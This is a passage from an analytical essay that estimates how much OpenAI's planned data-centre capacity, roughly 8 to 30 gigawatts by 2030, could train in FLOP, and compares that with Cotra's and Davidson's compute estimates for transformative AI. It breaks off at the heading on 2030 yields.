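# Do OpenAI's planned gigawatts match compute estimates for transformative AI?

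## What is being compared with what?

AI companies describe their data centres by how much electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts. Forecasters estimating when very powerful AI will arrive often count the arithmetic operations needed to train it. OpenAI aims for about 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to a company graphic described in Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*. A few conversions put the plan and the forecasts in the same units, so we can check whether the planned power would be enough to train such a system.

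The comparison is interesting only if computation largely determines what an AI system can do. One argument that it does is historical. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, points out that many of the algorithms behind recent AI had existed for decades and became competitive only once researchers had far more computation to run them on.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a statistical analysis of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training computation, release date and developer. Among the best models, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The training computation of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements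 in method shared across the field were worth a factor of 7.5.

Away from the frontier, computation predicts performance much less well. Across all 809 models it explains only about a third of the variation in scores, and Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn computation into performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that raw models often score below others that took less computation, but that the best score attainable after post-training (the further training that makes a raw model usable) rises steadily with computation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, probably because developers had better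 data. Computation is therefore a decent guide to where the frontier will be after several years of growth, but a poor guide to how a particular model will perform or how much capabilities will improve in a given year.

A capacity plan is still informative, because an outsider can use it to estimate which systems a company could train and perhaps guess which ones it expects to train. Construction sites are also harder to hide than research plans. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits because, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, construction is an early, concrete signal of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing.

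### Power, speed and amount

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to supply nearly a million homes. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) explains that the data-centre industry uses gigawatts as shorthand for how much electricity a facility can draw, and therefore how much computation it can deliver. A facility's capacity includes power for cooling and lighting, but companies sometimes report only the power for computing equipment. For example, Vantage reports 1.4 gigawatts for the computing equipment at the site it is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the whole site at about 2 gigawatts.

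A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data centre. People often confuse the two abbreviations, which look nearly the same.

A figure in gigawatts can't be converted into the size of a training run unless we also know how many operations per second the chips deliver for each watt and how long they run. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI could go from automating some work to automating all of it, puts the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip at about 100 trillion FLOP/s. If the chip draws 400 watts and runs for a day (86,400 seconds), it performs about 8.6 million trillion FLOP. Running it for a second day would double that total at the same power, and so would using a chip that was twice as fast on the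 same 400 watts.

Researchers write numbers this large as powers of ten. The A100's day of work is 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where 10¹⁸ is a one followed by eighteen zeros. Many authors type this as 8.6e18. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. One A100 would need about 160,000 years to do that much computation, so developers use very many chips at once.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁹ is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than 10²⁶. Tripling a fleet from 10 gigawatts to 30 looks like a large increase in a press release, but it adds only about half an order of magnitude.

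### Training, experiments and inference

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, and its training compute is the total FLOP it uses. Most of the forecasts use this quantity. But a company that owns or rents a data centre also needs the chips for other things.

Some of OpenAI's compute goes to experiments. Researchers try out ideas in smaller runs before they commit to a large one, but these trials cannot all be small. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, as Epoch AI reports in its essay on software progress. Experiments can therefore use a lot of compute, none of which counts towards the final training run of the released model.

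The rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model to do work, such as answering questions in ChatGPT. Inference is easy to spread over many locations because each user's question can be processed separately, whereas the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results. Training across several sites is becoming more practical, and Google DeepMind has already done it, but a company can't necessarily use all its gigawatts for a single training run.

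In a summary of its white paper *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI estimates that AI power is currently split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. It says the future split is uncertain because it depends on how fast demand for inference grows. With an equal split, only one of every three gigawatts would go to training, and several training runs might share it.

### What would count as transformative

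Transformative AI, as Ajeya Cotra defined it, is software with as much impact on the world as the industrial revolution. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast that most later ones build on or argue with. She told Filan (2021), in the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years and that transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. The factor of ten comes from the industrial revolution. Growth was roughly 0.1 percent a year before it and roughly 1 percent after, she said in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*.

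This definition specifies the software's effects, but not whether it is one program or a thousand, or whether it resembles a human mind. That makes it hard to estimate how many FLOP it would require, so Cotra instead estimates the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were put to work everywhere. She thinks a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and that something slightly less capable might be too. She told Filan that transformative AI could come sooner than this estimate implies, for instance through a collection of specialised models, or later, if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data and training environments.

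Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* instead considers full automation of cognitive work, by AI that can readily perform virtually every task that people do with their brains or could do remotely. "Readily" means that handing over the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson also distinguishes AI's ability to do the work from its actual replacement of workers. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it would automate almost no work. Full automation therefore depends on inference capacity as well as on a training run. He assumes that AI of this kind is harder to build than Cotra's transformative AI, and adds an order of magnitude to her central estimate of the training compute.

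A narrower target is the automation of AI research itself. People who expect dramatic change within a few years tend to put this first because it could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI systems and the improved systems do better research. The loop might die out if better methods depend on ever larger training runs, which the Epoch AI essay treats as a serious possibility. The Cold Takes piece *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, uses a target somewhat broader than AI research: AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

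The published compute estimates are for different targets. Cotra's biological anchors, which start from quantities such as the computing speed of the brain, estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Davidson's figures are for full automation of cognitive work, and the short-timeline forecasts of 2025 and 2026 depend mainly on the automation of AI research. A low estimate for automating AI research and a high estimate for transformative AI can therefore both be right. If AI systems that do AI research can keep building better successors, automating that research might even lead quickly to transformative AI, with no single enormous training run in between.

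With better algorithms or data, a model can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a stated year, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP with methods a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10³⁰ FLOP at 2020 methods. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) states its compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods, so comparing its figures directly with the raw output of a 2030 data centre mixes units.

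### Two questions

The first question is whether the planned gigawatts reach the estimated requirement. Answering it is mostly arithmetic, but the requirement is much more uncertain than the capacity. Estimates of OpenAI's capacity in 2030 might reasonably differ by a factor of a few, while Cotra's probability distribution for the computation a transformative model needs covers about 22 orders of magnitude. The answer will therefore usually depend more on which estimate of the requirement one believes than on whether a particular site in Texas opens on time.

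The second question is whether planning to build this much shows that OpenAI thinks the requirement is high. The argument would be roughly that a company expecting transformative AI within two or three years, from training runs not much bigger than today's, would have little reason to arrange for tens of gigawatts at the end of the decade. OpenAI is arranging for them, so by this argument it presumably expects to need far more computation than the short-timeline forecasters assume.

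Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a different reason for the construction. In Texas in September 2025, he said "This is what it takes to deliver AI" and noted that ChatGPT use had grown tenfold in 18 months (Fortune, 2025), which is an argument for more inference capacity. A company can want 30 gigawatts to serve its customers while holding almost any view about how much computation it takes to train transformative AI. The planned capacity could still turn out to be enough for such a training run, even if nobody at OpenAI chose it for that purpose.

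## How much capacity has OpenAI planned, and how much is likely to exist by 2030?

OpenAI has about 2.5 gigawatts of capacity running, several more under construction, and contracts for well over 10. It aims for 30 by 2030. Press reports often give one of these figures without making clear which it is. Only running capacity can train a model, so the compute available in 2030 depends on how much of the rest is running by then.

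Some of the figures are for a site's total power, and others are only for the power used by its computing equipment, called IT power. At OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimates 1.2 gigawatts of total power and 0.824 gigawatts of IT power. The gap is proportionally smaller at the New Mexico site, with 2.2 gigawatts of total power and 1.75 gigawatts of IT power. Where only the total is available, dividing it by 1.4 gives a rough estimate of IT power.

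### What is running now

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the first and last of these figures in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), and the company gave investors the whole series in a memo that April. Capacity tripled each year, and if that continued, OpenAI would pass 30 gigawatts, its aim for 2030, around the middle of 2028. It could therefore meet the aim with slower percentage growth than it has managed so far, but it would have to build much faster, adding an average of 5.6 gigawatts a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with 1.3 in 2025.

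The 1.9 gigawatts is probably IT power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the chance at 90 percent, partly because the alternative would imply surprisingly few chips. The figure probably excludes the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those might add another quarter to OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI may not be able to use them for research.

In September 2026 Epoch AI was still using the end-of-2025 figure as its latest for the whole company, so any newer total has to be added up from individual sites. Abilene is the best documented. In April Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings there were running, with 0.6 gigawatts of total power, which was probably a little early. Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operational, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the third and fourth buildings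 to late May. On 10 September Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, bringing the site to its full 824 megawatts. Oracle had given no date for them, and Epoch AI inferred it from how long an earlier building took.

About 206 of those megawatts were already running at the end of 2025. Adding the rest to the 1.9 gigawatts gives roughly 2.5 gigawatts of IT power in November 2026, or 2.3 if we count only what Oracle has confirmed. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, CoreWeave and others, and may have added capacity with them.

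### What is under construction or under contract

Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI surveyed the venture's seven US sites and found active development at all of them. The sites are Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas; Doña Ana County in New Mexico; Port Washington in Wisconsin; Saline Township in Michigan; and Lordstown in Ohio. Their planned capacity totals about 9.6 gigawatts, of which roughly 7 are for IT equipment. Epoch AI expects five of the six unfinished sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. Lordstown has no completion date, but it is mainly a server factory and would add at most 0.3 gigawatts.

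Those dates look achievable. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the whole campus took about 29. Work on the other sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which gives them about three years. The date for the New Mexico site already allows for delay. A stormwater permit indicates that construction will end in December 2027, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* assumes a year longer because in June 2026 the site had earthworks and early structural work but no finished roofs. Even a site that finishes a year after Epoch AI's date would be running well before the end of 2030.

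On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. "Secured" here means contracted, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear, and most of the capacity did not yet exist.

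OpenAI has since announced three more deals that bear on 2030. The largest is a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own. The 10 gigawatts in the headline of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) are new energy infrastructure for the site, and the IT power is about 8 gigawatts (OpenAI, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, mostly over existing power infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue until 2032. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is guaranteeing credit for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 gigawatts, so that part is the most likely to go ahead.

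OpenAI is developing its own campus in Georgia instead of leasing one. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of power, arriving in phases between 2028 and 2032. Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reports that the state's utility regulator has approved the contract, but the site plan still has to be reviewed. In July, OpenAI had not yet settled the design, phasing and financing.

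The smallest of the three should also be the quickest. TensorWave, a cloud company, will provide 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. OpenAI should get access to the first chips in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. Cloud companies also depend on their landlords to deliver the capacity they promise. Shortly before the announcement, TensorWave lost a separate lease of up to 650 megawatts in Texas because the parties missed the deadline for closing it.

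Adding up press releases would overstate the total, because a chip deal and a building deal can describe the same capacity. ServerNews describes the TensorWave contract as an extension of OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, so its 457 megawatts probably use chips that the partnership already covers. The Ohio campus will contain only Nvidia hardware, and any gigawatts that OpenAI buys from Nvidia for it are part of the 8 already counted. A Stargate total may also include deals that OpenAI has announced separately, because Bloomberg notes that the name has become a label for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. The safest method is to count buildings and treat chip deals as supplying their hardware.

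### The aim of 30 gigawatts

OpenAI stated its aim of 30 gigawatts in a memo to investors in April 2026. Kim, who read the memo, quotes the company in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* as having identified more than 8 gigawatts and "planning 30GW by 2030". A source told Kim that OpenAI had "line of sight" on another 14 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 22. The Ohio and Georgia projects, announced that summer, may well be part of those 14, so adding them to the total could count them twice. At least 8 of the 30 gigawatts had no identified source in April.

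OpenAI also told investors that it expected to have gigawatts in the low double digits in 2027, according to Bloomberg's account of the memo, which Gupta relays in *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* Given the construction dates, that would be hard to reach. OpenAI would have about 10.7 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2027 if every Stargate site opened in full a year early and Amazon delivered its whole 2 gigawatts. It could still reach its target by renting a lot of capacity in other companies' data centres, as it has done before, but most of its own large sites will open too late to help.

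FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) predicts 2.2 gigawatts at the end of 2027, citing building times of 18 to 36 months for new sites and delays to many US projects. This forecast is too low, since OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and the predicted total seems to cover little beyond the Stargate sites. But the point about building times is sound, so most of the growth between now and 2030 will probably come in 2028 or later.

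### Whether the money is enough

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene cost $31.2 billion and that the New Mexico site will cost $66.3 billion. Both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips, but Epoch AI probably used similar assumptions for both sites, so the match is weak evidence that the figure is right. A 2025 article, *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, puts the cost higher, at about $50 billion per gigawatt. For the Georgia project, the county gives a value of $20 billion and OpenAI's Sachin Katti puts it above $30 billion, according to W.Media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). Even the larger figure is only about $10 billion per gigawatt, presumably because it covers the buildings and electrical equipment but not the chips.

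The 28 gigawatts that OpenAI still needed at the end of 2025 would cost nearly $1.1 trillion at $38 billion per gigawatt, or $1.4 trillion at $50 billion. OpenAI has said it will spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it originally promised, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. Other reported totals are $750 billion and $856 billion. If OpenAI had to buy everything outright at $38 billion per gigawatt, these three budgets would pay for about 16, 20 and 23 gigawatts.

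But OpenAI rents virtually all the computing capacity it uses from cloud partners, which pay for the chips up front and recover the cost over several years, Epoch AI notes. OpenAI will lease the Ohio campus for 20 years and start paying for each part only when that part becomes available. If a gigawatt opens in late 2029, OpenAI would pay little more than a year of rent on it by the end of 2030.

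We can estimate the rent from what OpenAI has already paid. It spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Dividing that spending by the average fleet size, 1.25 gigawatts, gives about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. This seems plausible, since a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt spread over five years is $7.6 billion a year before electricity, interest and the cloud company's profit.

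If the fleet grows by the same percentage every year, from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, the rent over those five years would total about $660 billion. If the fleet instead reaches 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, in line with what OpenAI told investors, and then grows to 30 by the end of 2030, the rent would be about $840 billion because more of the capacity would be in use for longer. Both totals are within or close to the range of reported budgets. A budget of $600 billion would comfortably cover a fleet of 15 gigawatts in 2030.

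So the reported budgets do not rule out 30 gigawatts, but most of the cost would come later. At the same price, running 30 gigawatts throughout 2031 would cost about $390 billion. Cloud companies and their lenders will build on that scale only if they believe OpenAI's revenue will cover the rent, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand grows. A year of weak sales could therefore reduce OpenAI's 2030 capacity even if every builder kept to schedule. Judging by the expansion of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Hutcheson (2026) concludes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI computing. Suppliers also appear willing to take on large risks to keep projects moving. In Ohio, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB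 Energy has to sell the site for less than it cost.

### What might delay it

OpenAI has already dropped or paused several projects. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and gave up a site in Norway. The Abilene decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will have less total capacity, since the company says it moved the extra capacity, but it shows that even a large expansion at a working site can be dropped.

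Equipment is scarce across the industry. Tangermann relays reports from Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that roughly half of the US data centres due to open face delays or cancellation, partly because of shortages of electrical components. That figure combines delays with cancellations, although a Stargate site delayed from late 2028 to late 2029 would still count in full towards 2030 capacity. Finished capacity is nonetheless in short supply. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use while their gigawatt projects lagged. At least 33 sites of that size would be needed to provide one gigawatt.

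Local opposition may be the bigger problem, especially for projects that haven't broken ground. In November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and developers lost all but one, according to *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026). Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre development. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres* adds that Democratic victories in other states, including Georgia and Ohio, could expose half of the proposed US AI data-centre additions to stricter local scrutiny. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch.

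OpenAI depends most on these states. Its unfinished Stargate sites in Texas account for 3.2 gigawatts of total power, and the two largest deals it has announced since April are in Ohio and Georgia. A moratorium on new development might spare the Texas sites, where construction started in 2025. The Georgia project is more exposed because OpenAI is still designing it. Senator Raphael Warnock visited the area and called for a statewide moratorium, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. He can't impose one as a senator, but his position suggests that the project has little political support.

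OpenAI responded two days after the vote with promises it calls the National Community Compact, which it says it had planned before the results. It says it will pay the full cost of its electricity and the related infrastructure, give financial guarantees in case it delays or cancels a project, stop using most non-disclosure agreements with public officials, and use less power when demand is high. In Georgia, the utility can already cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts at such times, nearly a third of the total. The promises are voluntary, but OpenAI wants lawmakers to make similar ones binding on the whole industry. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, conceded that some projects might be delayed.

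### Three cases for the end of 2030

The table adds up the known projects in gigawatts of IT power. The first column assumes that everything arrives on time, and the second that every unfinished project slips by a year. The third assumes that half of the capacity at the unfinished Stargate sites, Amazon and TensorWave never arrives, that Ohio stops after its first 800 megawatts, and that Georgia doesn't open by 2030. For the years after 2028, the table assumes that the Ohio campus grows evenly until 2032 and that Georgia's power arrives in five equal yearly steps. The first two columns also assume that all of Amazon's capacity is ready by 2030, but its delivery dates are a guess.

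| Capacity at the end of 2030 (GW of IT power) | On time | A year late | Half missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running in November 2026 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Six unfinished Stargate sites | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Amazon | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| TensorWave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pike County, Ohio | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 16.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |

The last column implies a low case of 8 gigawatts. That outcome would require a few years of widespread cancellations and almost no new deals, perhaps because demand for AI had stalled. OpenAI would still have more than three times the capacity it has running today.

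The middle case is 15 gigawatts. Projects of this size can be expected to run about a year late, but that would reduce capacity in 2030 only slightly because most of the Stargate sites have two years to spare. Some projects will probably fail, but OpenAI will also sign new deals, and the middle case assumes these roughly cancel out. If OpenAI keeps signing contracts as quickly as it did in 2026, 15 gigawatts will be too low.

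The high case is 30 gigawatts, OpenAI's own aim. Reaching it would require about 13 gigawatts beyond everything in the table, even if nothing in the table is delayed. Stargate sites take about three years to build, so at that pace builders would have to break ground on nearly all of the extra capacity by the end of 2027. OpenAI could get capacity sooner by renting data centres that other companies have already started, as it did with Amazon. Thirty gigawatts by the end of 2030 is therefore possible but unlikely, and OpenAI could miss that date by a year or two without giving up the aim.

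All three figures are for IT power. With cooling and other overheads, the totals are roughly 11, 21 and 42 gigawatts. If OpenAI's 30 gigawatts means total power, the high case falls to about 21 gigawatts of IT power, which is still well above the middle case.

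## How much computation does a gigawatt deliver?

In 100 days of training, a gigawatt of the chips due in late 2028 would do about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 20 times the computation that went into Grok 4. That figure is for a gigawatt of a site's total power. A gigawatt of IT power would do about 1.4 × 10²⁸, because none of it goes to cooling. Both come from the same formula:

Training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of running

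The number of chips is the site's power, less overhead, divided by the power each chip draws. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

### From the power line to the chips

Less than half of a data centre's power reaches its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates where the rest goes at a site with Nvidia's Blackwell servers. For every watt the chips draw, the other processors, memory and links in the same server draw another 0.53 watts. Switches and management computers outside the servers add 14 percent to the servers' power, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40 percent to the new total. The site therefore draws 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts for each watt the chips draw, so the chips get about 41 percent of its power.

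The factor for cooling and losses varies most between sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which tend to run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for most others. Nvidia claims 1.25 for liquid-cooled Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin, the next generation. Those figures may be annual averages, though, and a site needs enough power for cooling on the hottest day. Lowering the factor from 1.4 to 1.1 would raise the computation per gigawatt by about a quarter, but would make no difference where capacity is stated as IT power. For the overhead within the computing equipment, Epoch AI now uses 1.74 (1.53 multiplied by 1.14), compared with 1.96 in its 2024 calculation for the H100.

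Suppose a site with one gigawatt of total power contained only H100s. Dividing by 2.44 leaves about 410 megawatts for the chips, and each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the site could run about 585,000 of them. An H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which frontier training runs generally can't do. The site would therefore peak at about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

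### Utilisation

No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained it with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed the chips would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in 72 days, so they achieved about 38 percent of their peak.

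The 38 percent figure already includes pauses for crashes and restarts because it is calculated over the full 72 days. In a power budget for a 100-megawatt site, Nvidia counts a tenth of the power as lost to failures, restarts and saving the model's progress. Subtracting that from the 38 percent would count the same loss twice.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40 percent utilisation for 8-bit training as well. That is probably too high for 2028 chips. Epoch AI notes that utilisation falls as training runs use more chips. Memory speed is also growing more slowly than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's Rubin chip does 8-bit arithmetic nearly nine times as fast as an H100 but reads its memory only about six times as fast.

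Rubin also slows down when part of the work needs more precise numbers, because its 16-bit speed is less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed. If a tenth of a run's operations stayed in 16 bits, Rubin would lose a quarter of its peak speed, and Llama's 38 percent utilization would fall to 29 percent. If 30 percent of the operations stayed in 16 bits, utilization would fall to 19 percent. A central estimate of 30 percent utilization, with a range of 20 to 40 percent, seems reasonable.

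At 30 percent utilisation, the gigawatt of H100s would do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

### Number formats

A chip can store a number in 8 bits or 16. Eight-bit numbers are less precise, but an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second with the same power. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so 8-bit speed is the right basis for estimating what a data centre can train.

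The choice of number format matters much more for newer chips. According to Nvidia, a single Rubin chip does 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8 bits but only 4 × 10¹⁵ in 16 bits. The usual rule of halving the 8-bit speed would therefore overstate Rubin's 16-bit speed by a factor of about 2.2. H100-equivalents have the same problem because Epoch AI defines them by 8-bit speed. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s in 8-bit training but only four in 16-bit training.

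Much of the recent improvement in chips comes from this shift to lower precision. Nvidia's figures imply that a watt of facility power delivers at least four times as much 8-bit computation with Rubin as with the H100, but perhaps only twice as much 16-bit computation. Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin that is twice its 8-bit speed. In 2024 Epoch AI thought it was unclear whether 4-bit training would be useful and left it out of its projections. If developers can use 4-bit precision for whole training runs, a gigawatt could deliver twice as much computation as it does at 8-bit precision.

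This complicates the comparison with older estimates of what transformative AI requires. An estimate based on the brain's computing speed gives a number of operations, but the brain doesn't use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Cotra's estimate dates from 2020, before 8-bit training was common. Counting an 8-bit operation as a full operation is fair if it contributes about as much to training as a 16-bit one, and developers' switch to 8-bit training suggests that it nearly does. If it contributes less, the yields below would fall by up to half for Blackwell and up to three quarters for Rubin.

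### Why a gigawatt will deliver more in 2030

The efficiency of leading chips, in operations per second per watt, doubles every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI also reports that a broader set of chips used for AI improved by only 26 percent a year. Both rates are useful for estimating efficiency in 2030, since OpenAI won't fill every building with the most efficient chip on the market.

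Nvidia plans to keep releasing new chips every year. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* describes a schedule in which Rubin ships in volume in the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Rubin Ultra puts four pieces of silicon in each package instead of Rubin's two, which makes the package faster but doesn't necessarily save power. When Nvidia presented the roadmap in March 2026, it said Feynman would have stacked silicon and custom memory but gave no performance figures. Any estimate for 2030 therefore has to extrapolate the trend for at least two years.

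By Nvidia's own optimistic estimate, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, with a combined peak of 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit FLOP/s. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that would be 3.5 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as with H100s. The estimate depends on MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for moving unused power between chips and reducing the energy spent on cooling. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* reports Nvidia's claim that MaxLPS allows up to 40 percent more chips to run on the same power.

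The extra chips help when others are idle or waiting for data. They would help less in a training run that keeps every chip busy, because the site couldn't run them all at full power at once. Without the extra 40 percent, Nvidia's figure falls to 2.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Nvidia also advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as with Blackwell, but that measures how quickly a finished model produces text, so it is a poor guide to training performance.

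OpenAI also has deals for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips that it is designing with Broadcom, RTÉ reports. AMD competes directly with Nvidia, so it seems reasonable to assume that its chips are about as efficient as Nvidia's from the same year. The Broadcom chips' contribution is harder to estimate because OpenAI describes the first of them, Jalapeño, as a new design made for inference. A gigawatt of Jalapeños might contribute to a training run only by taking over work that would otherwise occupy other chips.

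### The yield in late 2028

In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, would have 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 gigawatts of total power by the end of 2028, or 2.1 million per gigawatt. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 30 percent utilisation, one gigawatt would deliver 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

Epoch AI has since lowered the first number by 14 percent, to 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Its April estimate extrapolated the general trend in efficiency, while its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (updated in July) assigns Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips to the buildings according to when each building should open. At 140 megawatts per building, the first five get about 308,000 H100-equivalents each and the last five about 416,000 each.

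But Epoch AI also raised its projection for the New Mexico site, from 4.6 million to 5.1 million H100-equivalents. The two sites still average 2.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of total power, so the result of 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP hardly changes. They average about 2.8 million per gigawatt of IT power, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts of IT power, or 1.24 million per gigawatt. The projected yield in New Mexico is 2.4 times higher, and that improvement is still to come. The two sites are roughly three years apart, so the gain is about a third each year, between the 26 and 40 percent trends.

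Nvidia's specifications for an announced product suggest that these projections are not too high. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to Nvidia, a Rubin Ultra rack will use 600 kilowatts and deliver 5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit FLOP/s for training. Adding 14 percent to the rack's power for equipment outside it gives 3.7 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, about a third more than the average for Shackelford and New Mexico.

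### The yield in 2030

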